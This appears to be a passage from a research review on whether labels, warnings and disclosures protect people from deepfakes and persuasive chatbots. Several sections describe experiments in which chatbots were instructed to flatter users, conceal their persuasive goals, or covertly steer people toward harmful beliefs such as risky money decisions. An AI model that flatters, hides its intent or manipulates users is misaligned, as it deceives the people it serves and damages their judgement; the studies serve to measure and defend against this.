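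Participants were less confident that platforms would apply labels correctly. In the survey group where every label was accurate, 67.3 percent still said they had noticed AI-made images without a label. The question may have prompted this answer, but the result suggests that users will not necessarily recognize accurate labeling. Asked which mistake was worse, 47.5 percent said that missing and wrongly applied labels were equally bad. About a third considered missing labels worse, and 17.4 percent considered wrongly applied ones worse.

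Many people also take a label about origin as information about truth. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, participants on average rated every label as at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true, including labels that only described how it was made. Some people use the phrase "AI-generated" as an insult. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that some reviewers used it as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing, while others cited concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist.

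This reputation gives honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a creator who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it, and feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. Meta faced the same objection on a larger scale when users complained that its "Made with AI" label had wrongly flagged their pictures. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the company hurriedly changed the wording to "AI info".

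More detailed labels could show whether AI retouched a photograph or invented it. LeeYouk and Karahalios built a system in which creators record which parts of an image AI changed and why, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Creators said it helped them explain their decisions, and viewers used the records to judge posts. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the picture. LeeYouk and Karahalios also cite research on news articles in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but trust the article less, even though they had said they preferred the detail.

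## Experiments with fake videos that viewers are told are fake

A filmed confession is evidence only if it records a real event. In theory, then, a label identifying the film as fake should remove nearly all of its influence on anyone who notices and believes the label.

### A staged confession

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, American participants learned about John Carter, a fictional local government official, and then watched a 60-second video that seemed to be hidden-camera footage of him in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. An actor played Carter in the real version, and the researchers made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating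 words.

Some participants saw either a specific or a generic warning before the video. The specific warning read "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while the generic one was only a request to be aware that deepfake videos exist. Both included a short definition of the term.

Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone without evidence. Participants also explained their ratings, so the researchers could count how many thought Carter was guilty because of what the video showed.

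The first experiment compared the deepfake, preceded by the specific warning, with the control video. Of the warned viewers, 53.3 percent judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 12.0 percent of the control group. The warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office. The second experiment added unwarned viewers and the real confession, which made it possible to measure how much a warning helps.

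| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control, confession inaudible | 10.4% | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake was almost as convincing as the real confession. It raised the share of participants who judged Carter guilty from 10.4 percent in the control group to 86.5 percent, an increase of 76.1 percentage points. With the specific warning, the share was 47.1 percent, still 36.7 points above the control group. The warning therefore removed 39.4 of the 76.1 points, or about half of the deepfake's influence. The average guilt ratings suggest a slightly larger reduction, a little over 60 percent.

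The deepfakes still influenced many viewers who appeared to believe the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 53.8 percent of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of it, almost the same share as in the whole group. In the second experiment, the figure was 44.7 percent among the 47 people who had seen either warning and thought the deepfake was fake. Some of these people may have been only half convinced, because the researchers counted "maybe yes" as agreement.

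The third experiment used newer technology, a deepfake generated entirely with AI. British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. With the specific warning, the share who believed the confession because of the video fell from 87.5 to 56.0 percent. Of the 30 warned viewers who thought the video was fake, half still relied on it. This experiment had no control video, so it cannot show what share of the video's influence the warning removed.

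### Did viewers believe the fake or follow the story?

The estimate that the warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence is imprecise, because only 37 people saw the deepfake without a warning and 34 saw it after the specific warning. By a rough calculation, the warning could have removed anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the influence. The evidence that some influence remained is stronger, since warned viewers gave higher guilt ratings than the control group in both experiments that compared them.

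It is less clear what that remaining influence means. John Carter does not exist, so participants had to judge his guilt within a story in which only the video dealt with the bribe. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction", a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, may have confused participants about what counted as evidence. They cannot rule out that part of the effect arose because participants overlooked this structure.

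In their defence, the researchers point out that filmgoers readily judge characters guilty even though they know the film is fiction. But this comparison may weaken their case, because a filmgoer who calls the murderer guilty has understood the story correctly and has not been deceived. A stronger point in their favour is that none of the participants' written explanations suggested confusion about the fictional set-up.

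The problem affects the estimate of how much influence the video kept after a warning more than the estimate of how much the warning helped, because warned and unwarned viewers judged the same fictional man. Viewers also had some reason to doubt the warning, because it included no information about who had flagged the video or how. Those who concluded that the video was fake cited flaws in it more often than they cited the warning.

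### A larger test with a false witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. The team included Clark and Lewandowsky, so this is not an independent check. Their first experiment was a conceptual replication (a test of the same idea with different material) with 1,250 British adults, about 250 in each of five groups.

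All participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. The text included a comment by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, but gave no reason to suspect him. Four groups then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman claimed to have seen Whittaker driving the car, while a control group saw no video. Two of the four groups first saw a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to be false.

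The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt (d of about 0.76, by a rough calculation from the published results), but warned viewers still thought him more likely to be guilty than the control group did. Some of this remaining suspicion may be reasonable, since a claim that is "likely to be false" could still be true. Spearing and colleagues also point to the continued influence effect, since the story has no culprit without the accusation.

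The experiment also varied the woman's accent. The researchers expected British participants to find her less credible with an Indian accent than with a British one, but the participants found her more credible with the Indian accent. They may have noticed more flaws in the artificial voice when it used a familiar accent. The warning worked about equally well with both accents.

In a second experiment with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers gave lower guilt ratings when she had a bad record. But the warning had a smaller effect when she was introduced as a fraudster (d of 0.27) than when she was introduced as a doctor (d of about 0.73), probably because her record had already removed some of the influence that the warning would otherwise have removed. Together, the warning and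 the bad record roughly halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned video of the doctor.

If the video is fake, the woman never made the accusation, and her record is irrelevant. Yet the published results imply that her record affected warned viewers' guilt ratings, with a d of roughly 0.45. Many of them apparently still treated the clip as testimony. Spearing and colleagues do not recommend discrediting people in this way, because it could harm someone over words they never spoke.

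These experiments had large groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining influence. But they also used fictional people, so the question about nested fiction remains open. The warnings appeared on their own screen, and Spearing and colleagues expect the subtler labels on real platforms to be less effective.

### Reputations of real politicians

Studies of real politicians avoid the problem of fictional characters, and they show that a fake can do harm even when people do not believe it. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, used faked clips of two politicians. Representative Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

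*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research conducted with more than 3,000 adults over a week in 2021. Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported the politician beforehand. The videos did not persuade viewers of their message, since Americans who saw the fake Pelosi clip became no more favourable to the riot.

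A point-by-point fact-check straight after the clip made the participants who saw it believe the clip even less, but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the clip, with tips on spotting fabricated news, had almost no effect, perhaps because most viewers already suspected that the clips were fake. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but the corrections did not contribute to this.

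The clips were crude by current standards, with visual glitches and actors' voices. The politicians also expressed views that were wildly out of character, which made the deception easy to spot. A subtler fake might deceive more people, but there would then also be more false belief for a correction to remove.

Other research is more favourable to fact-checks. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fakes that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalistic fact-checks reduced the harm. The results may differ because a fact-check can remove the whole reason for thinking less of someone accused of corruption, but may do less against the unpleasant impression left by a familiar politician who appears to rant. Neither study tested this explanation.

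### Remembering which clips were fake

Labels seem to work better when researchers test memory. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people 51 short clips of President Joe Biden. Text below each clip correctly labeled it an "actual video" or a "Deepfake". Later in the same session, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to recall the labels. They correctly recalled the labels for 93.8 percent of the fakes and 84.2 percent of the real clips.

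Some of this success may have come from guessing. Many of the fake statements were outlandish, such as a proposal to give the White House a more politically correct name. Participants who found the fake statements more believable remembered the labels less well. Every group saw labels, so the experiment cannot show how many fakes people would have identified from the statements alone.

When participants made mistakes, they tended to remember real clips as fake. If this also happens outside the laboratory, labels on fakes could gradually lead people to doubt things a politician really said.

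Participants' opinion of Biden did not change significantly. Because everyone saw labels on every clip, and nearly half of the clips were genuine, the experiment cannot show whether the labels protected his reputation or whether unlabelled fakes would have hurt it. Good recall also does not guarantee resistance, since many of the viewers who judged John Carter guilty knew that his confession was fake.

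### What generic warnings do

A generic warning could help by making people look more closely. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested this with 1,093 people in Britain, using a skilful deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, participants who saw the deepfake among four genuine clips were no more likely to notice anything out of the ordinary (32.9 percent) than those who saw only genuine clips (34.1 percent).

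Another group was warned that at least one of the five clips was fake but not told which, so the warning fell between generic and specific. In this group, 21.6 percent picked just the deepfake, while 45 percent picked more than one clip and so called at least one genuine clip fake.

The test was strict because a single mistake about any of the five clips counted as failure. Someone who judged each clip correctly 65 percent of the time would get all five right about 12 percent of the time (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12). Among participants who labeled just one clip fake, 39.3 percent chose the deepfake, nearly twice the 20 percent expected from guessing, but most still chose a genuine clip.

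Tenhundfeld and colleagues, citing a 2022 version of this research, write that warnings doubled people's ability to identify deepfakes. That comparison needs care because, in the published experiment, unwarned viewers were asked about anything out of the ordinary, while warned viewers had to find a fake they knew was there.

The Cruise deepfake is old, and newer studies differ on how well people detect fakes. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) reports that people in a large study could not identify fake photographs but spotted fake videos better than software did. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that viewers' answers, brain responses and eye movements did not reliably distinguish real videos from fake ones. The results probably depend on the quality of the fakes, so advice to watch for visible flaws is likely to become outdated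 quickly.

Generic warnings can also make people doubt genuine footage. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that general information about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve video clips, whether fake or real. In the second John Carter experiment, the generic warning did not make viewers more likely to call the deepfake fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt after both the deepfake and the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings.

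Their own results leave some doubt about this advice. The generic warning reduced the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video. The reduction was 24 percentage points for the fake confession and 7.6 for the real one. Viewers may have noticed flaws in the deepfake that made the warning seem relevant. But the groups were too small to establish that the warning had a larger effect on viewers of the fake video than on viewers of the real one.

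Even if the difference is real, a generic warning would do more harm than good where genuine videos greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose 1,000 people each watch a different confession video, and ten of the videos are fake. With the effects from the experiment, a generic warning would prevent about two false judgements of guilt (10 × 0.24 = 2.4) and about 75 correct ones (990 × 0.076 ≈ 75). These numbers would be equal only if roughly a quarter of the videos were fake. A specific warning that appears only on fakes avoids preventing correct judgements in this way, although labels on some videos may still change how people judge the rest.

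### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that people gain by dismissing real, incriminating recordings as fake. According to the Brennan Center's *deepfakes elections and shrinking liars dividend*, they expect this benefit to grow as the public learns about deepfakes. In September 2025, President Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was made with AI, after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026).

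Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When the scandal was presented in text, the false denial won back support, even among people from the other party. In one experiment, the share who would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, according to Brookings' *watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The denial mostly failed when the scandal was presented on video.

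A newer experiment found a liar's dividend for video as well. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of a US politician slurring words in a speech. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

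The two results may be compatible, because the studies compared the lie with different responses. For video, Schiff and colleagues compared it with silence, while the German experiment compared it with an apology, which may have confirmed that the politician was drunk. The German researchers estimated that doubts about the video accounted for only 0.20 points of the lie's 1.22-point benefit. Much of the rest could reflect the harm that apologising did to the politician, which the experiment could have measured by including a group that read no statement.

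Hameleers and Marquart (2023) found that falsely calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible to viewers for at least three days, but did not change their policy preferences. Viewers also found more extreme accusations less credible than milder ones.

People can also reject a claim that a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people in Sudan responded when a public figure dismissed a recording as AI-made. Most commenters in the qualitative analysis did not believe the claim, because they thought AI at the time could not produce the inside jokes and local jargon in the recording. This reasoning becomes less reliable as AI improves.

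If a platform wrongly labels real evidence as fake, it can help a guilty official in the same way, even if the official never lies about it. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning before the real confession, the share of viewers who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. In the influencer experiment, the drop after a false warning was smaller, from 83.3 to 78.9 percent.

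## Experiments with disclosures in live chatbot conversations

Unlike a video or an article, a chatbot can answer objections and change its approach mid-conversation. In experiments with live chatbots, telling people they were talking to an AI usually made little difference. Telling them what the AI was trying to do protected them considerably in some cases, but not when the chatbot was flattering them.

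### Identity and intent in a political conversation

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr directly compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure. In July 2026 they recruited 1,500 UK adults and randomly assigned each person one of 60 policy proposals. The proposals came from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI had been especially persuasive on most of them, so the chatbot would probably have had less influence on an average issue.

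Participants first rated their proposal on three scales from 0 to 100. Two of the three groups then saw a disclosure card, which they could not skip for ten seconds. Everyone then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds. The survey described the chat as outreach by a campaign for the policy. The model had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. Its server had no information about which card a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure. After the chat, participants rated the proposal again.

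Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. An ordinary significance test can't show that the identity disclosure had no effect, because an experiment may be too small to detect one. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set that threshold in advance at 3.7 points in either direction.

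After adjustment for participants' first ratings and the issue, the group with the identity disclosure moved 0.06 points more than the group without one. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.97 points less persuasion to 2.08 points more, well within the test's limits of 3.7 points in either direction. (The interval is 90 percent because the test checks each limit separately at the 5 percent level.) Even a 1.97-point reduction would have removed only about 16 percent of the chatbot's 12.6-point influence. The disclosure told participants little, since nearly all of them already knew they were talking to an AI.

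The intent disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues in a model that combines information across issues. It reduced persuasion on both the more persuadable and the less persuadable half of the issues. Only 79.1 percent of those who saw the disclosure recalled it correctly afterwards. If it affected only these people, it reduced their attitude change by about 8.6 points. Their attitudes would still have moved by around 4.5 points, assuming they would otherwise have moved as much as the identity group's.

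Among people who saw the intent disclosure, 15.5 percent used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1 percent of the control group. They did not resist by leaving early, and wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0). Outside an experiment, people could also refuse to talk to the chatbot, so the disclosure might protect them more than it did in the experiment.

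Campaigns may have good reason to oppose such a rule. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A health agency that uses a chatbot to give accurate advice could face the same reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this trade-off, since governments may want to use persuasive chatbots to inform the public.

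It is unclear which part of the disclosure worked, because the experiment tested disclosing the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal together. A shorter notice stating only the goal might work just as well, or people might react mainly to learning that the chatbot was hiding something.

### When people think they are talking to a person

An identity disclosure can matter more when people would otherwise believe they are talking to a human. Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) found in a field experiment on sales calls that customers bought far less often if the caller disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Newer experiments on correcting false beliefs have produced mixed results.

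Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it. Half of the participants thought they were talking to an AI, while the others were told they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups.

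In their comments, 45 percent of the second group clearly described the expert as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI. They conclude that the chatbot's facts and evidence changed people's minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this conclusion because it links larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument and not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

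The chatbot's stated identity did matter in a similar experiment on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) introduced the same chatbot either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a student. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when the chatbot was introduced as an AI and 13.8 points when it was introduced as a person. Disclosing that the partner was an AI therefore reduced the effect by about 43 percent (5.9 / 13.8 ≈ 0.43).

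That figure may be too high. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but had no reason to exclude similarly suspicious people from the AI group. The people who remained in the human group may therefore have been unusually trusting. They did not differ from the excluded participants in age, education or initial belief, which makes this less likely.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about the source when their health is at stake, or that they have become more wary of AI since the earlier experiment. They did not test either explanation. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this accounted statistically for much of the difference.

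Disclosing that a speaker is an AI is therefore most likely to change behaviour on a phone call or in a chat where people would otherwise take it for a person. However, in the COVID-19 experiment, the AI label made a correction of false beliefs less persuasive.

### Warnings about flattery

Sycophantic, or flattering, chatbots are common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 percent of posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and where the forum's users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

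Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warnings could prevent this. Each of their 2,610 participants had experienced a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Participants discussed their conflict over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

One group saw no notice, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

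The identity disclosure had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings lowered moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity and ethics (d of 0.18 and 0.16). Participants who saw them also considered the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But neither warning significantly changed how right participants thought they had been in the conflict (d of 0.08 and 0.09) or their willingness to repair it.

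These results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. For participants' belief that they were right, the confidence intervals for the explicit warnings included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which exceed that threshold. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, where any benefit of the strongest warning was probably below 0.09. The effects on trust were also small, so the contrast between changed opinions of the chatbot and unchanged behaviour is smaller than it first appears.

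The experiment also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence the warnings removed, because everyone talked to the sycophantic version and rated their own behaviour only after the conversation. A group with a neutral chatbot would have shown how much influence there was to remove. If flattery raised people's belief that they were right by a hypothetical 0.4 standard deviations, a warning that halved its influence would have an effect of 0.2, which is about the largest effect the results don't rule out.

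Warnings about flattery may also fail in political conversations. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes.

### Warnings about political bias

Warning people that a chatbot is biased may be less effective than telling them which way it leans. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model was instructed to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold, without deceiving them.

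Before the conversation, one group read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Another read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A third also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The control group read nothing.

In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training data made this drop 23 percent smaller, and the version with details about Altman made it 28 percent smaller. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

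The chatbot in this experiment defended the expert consensus, so the warnings helped preserve participants' misconceptions. Political opponents of an AI company could use the same kind of message to make accurate information less persuasive, an effect similar to the liar's dividend.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) went further in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by pointing out manipulation during the conversation. Their 488 American participants chose a topic they felt unsure about and asked for advice from a chatbot secretly set up to steer them towards a harmful belief. For instance, someone who asked about managing money might be encouraged to take large risks.

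After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants without the notice and tags.

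This is the largest reduction in any of these chatbot experiments, but the tags came directly from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply. In ordinary use, software would not have that plan and would have to recognise manipulation from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them (between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

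The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the tags led people to object, the chatbot may have put less pressure on them, which would explain part of the reduction. A more persistent chatbot might overcome their objections. And because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment did not test how people would react to mistaken tags on honest advice.

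### Why some warnings worked and others did not

| Notice | What the chatbot did | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | Argued for a policy | No meaningful change |
| Intent disclosure | Argued for a policy | About half removed |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | Corrected an economic misconception | 23 to 28 percent removed |
| Tags on manipulative replies | Gave advice with a harmful hidden goal | 78 percent removed |
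| Warning that the chatbot may agree wrongly | Took the user's side in a personal conflict | No reliable change |
| Warning about flattery | Flattered the user in political discussions | No reduction in overconfidence |

The best-tested explanation for these differences is how much detail the disclosure gives. Adding the chatbot's goal and instructions to an identity disclosure halved persuasion, and saying which party an AI favoured worked better than a general notice about bias. Each experiment varied the detail in the notice while keeping the chatbot the same.

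A lack of detail could also explain why the flattery warnings failed. Participants read that the chatbot "may" agree with people who were wrong, although it had been instructed to take the user's side every time. A true intent disclosure would have read something like "This chatbot has been instructed to tell you that you were right." The experiment didn't test such a notice, so this explanation is a guess. The warnings also appeared only as a banner, whereas participants in the political experiment first had to spend ten seconds on a page with the disclosure card.

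Another possible reason is that flattery concerns the user's own behaviour rather than an outside topic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere, but they did not compare personal and impersonal topics. Marvel and Ju's result counts against this explanation, because their warnings failed in conversations about politics.

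Sycophantic chatbots may influence people's attitudes partly by giving them one-sided facts. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. In the third, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers separated one-sided facts from praise and agreement. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while the praise and agreement made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same is true of personal conflicts, a warning would need to make people look for facts the chatbot left out.

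PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots led ideally rational users into false beliefs. Warning these simulated users did not fully protect them. The model cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it shows that a warning can fail even when emotion plays no part.

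People might also react more strongly to a campaign's motive than to a system's tendency. No experiment has separated the two with everything else held constant. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found a clear effect from a warning that described a bias in the training data without saying that anyone had intended it. A warning can therefore work without mentioning a hidden motive, although dislike of the other party may have had a similar effect.

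It may also matter whether people resist persuasion by defending an opinion they already hold, as they can against a political campaign, or by arguing against themselves, as they must against a flattering chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found weak evidence against this idea. Their intent disclosure increased counterarguing, and the increase did not differ significantly between people who initially supported the policy and those who opposed it.

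Researchers could test these explanations together by having a flattering chatbot discuss personal conflicts with some people and politics with others. Half of each group would see the vague warning, and the other half would see the chatbot's actual instructions. Participants would rate their views before and after the conversation, and a neutral chatbot would serve as the control.

### Short lessons about AI

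Teaching people how chatbots work is another way to prepare them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. They spent about four minutes reading it on average. Another 17 students read only a brief introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

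| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The rise in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant, but the drop in accepting wrong advice was not. Students who had only read the introduction accepted 80.9 percent of the correct advice and 55.9 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of 25 points. Students who also had the lesson accepted 63.2 percent of the correct advice and 48.7 percent of the wrong advice, a gap of about 14 points. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. The experiment had only 36 students, so these figures are very uncertain.

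Students who read the lesson also felt they understood ChatGPT better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study to suggest that a false sense of understanding may make people rely more on AI. But the study does not support that suggestion well, because the students who felt better informed accepted less of ChatGPT's advice overall.

Directly encouraging distrust has not worked either. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people sorted images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

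Longer lessons may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how 13- to 15-year-olds checked and used a chatbot's answers in a science task. But Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so length alone cannot explain the different results. None of these lessons dealt with a chatbot that was trying to deceive its user, and learning to check a maths answer may not help someone notice when a chatbot leaves out facts to win an argument.

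### Reminders in companion chatbots

Some people talk to a chatbot every day as a friend or partner. New York and California want companies to remind these users that the chatbot is not human, according to the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2026). The reminders are meant to protect people from becoming emotionally dependent on a machine.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue against this approach in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. They think constant or regular reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). A lonely person who confides in a chatbot after a bad day may be upset about the day and then, as The Independent describes the argument, also about being fundamentally separate from the chatbot.

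Their article is an opinion piece, not an experiment. The evidence that reminders may be ineffective is better than the evidence that they do harm. Most users of a companion app presumably know that it is software, and identity disclosures had no measurable benefit in the experiments on politics and personal conflicts. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" also did not make participants feel less understood or cared for. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not specifically recruit lonely people, and their participants had no long relationship with the chatbot. Another study they cite, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), found that an AI label made people feel less heard.

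But companion chatbots may also harm lonely people. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which may have made them lonelier over time. In that case, a painful reminder could still be worthwhile if it led someone to call a friend, though a person with no friend to call might lose the comfort of the chatbot and gain nothing. The study followed people's use of chatbots and did not test reminders.

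Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders can be useful in some situations, and they call for research on when to show them and when to pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. To find out, researchers could randomly assign regular users of a companion app to different reminders for several months, and record their distress, loneliness and time spent with other people.

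Such a trial could also include a notice about the company's interests. Users already know that their companion is a machine, but they may not know whether its developer designed it to keep them talking. The experiments on political persuasion suggest that this kind of information is more likely to change behaviour than a reminder that the chatbot is not human, though it could also hurt a lonely user more.

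## Follow-up studies of how long protection lasts

Most of the experiments on labels, fake videos and chatbots measured people's reactions within minutes of a notice. But an employee who takes a course in January may not hear a cloned voice until autumn, and someone who uses social media every day may see the same AI label thousands of times. Protection can weaken because people forget lessons over time, although repeating the lessons can strengthen them. It can also weaken because people habituate to warnings they see repeatedly.

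### Phishing knowledge after a tutorial

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed a German state surveying office for a year after a compulsory three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. In the test, employees sorted 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing. Most of the phishing emails looked plausible and could be identified only by the link address or attachment type. The researchers tested different employees at each interval, so practice with the test could not raise later scores.

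They scored the answers by sensitivity, the measure Höltervennhoff and colleagues used for social media posts. A score of 0 means that a person cannot tell the two kinds apart. Average sensitivity was 1.11 before the tutorial and 2.13 straight after it. It was 1.60 after four months, 1.45 after six and 1.39 after eight. About half of the gain remained after four months, a third after six and just over a quarter after eight.

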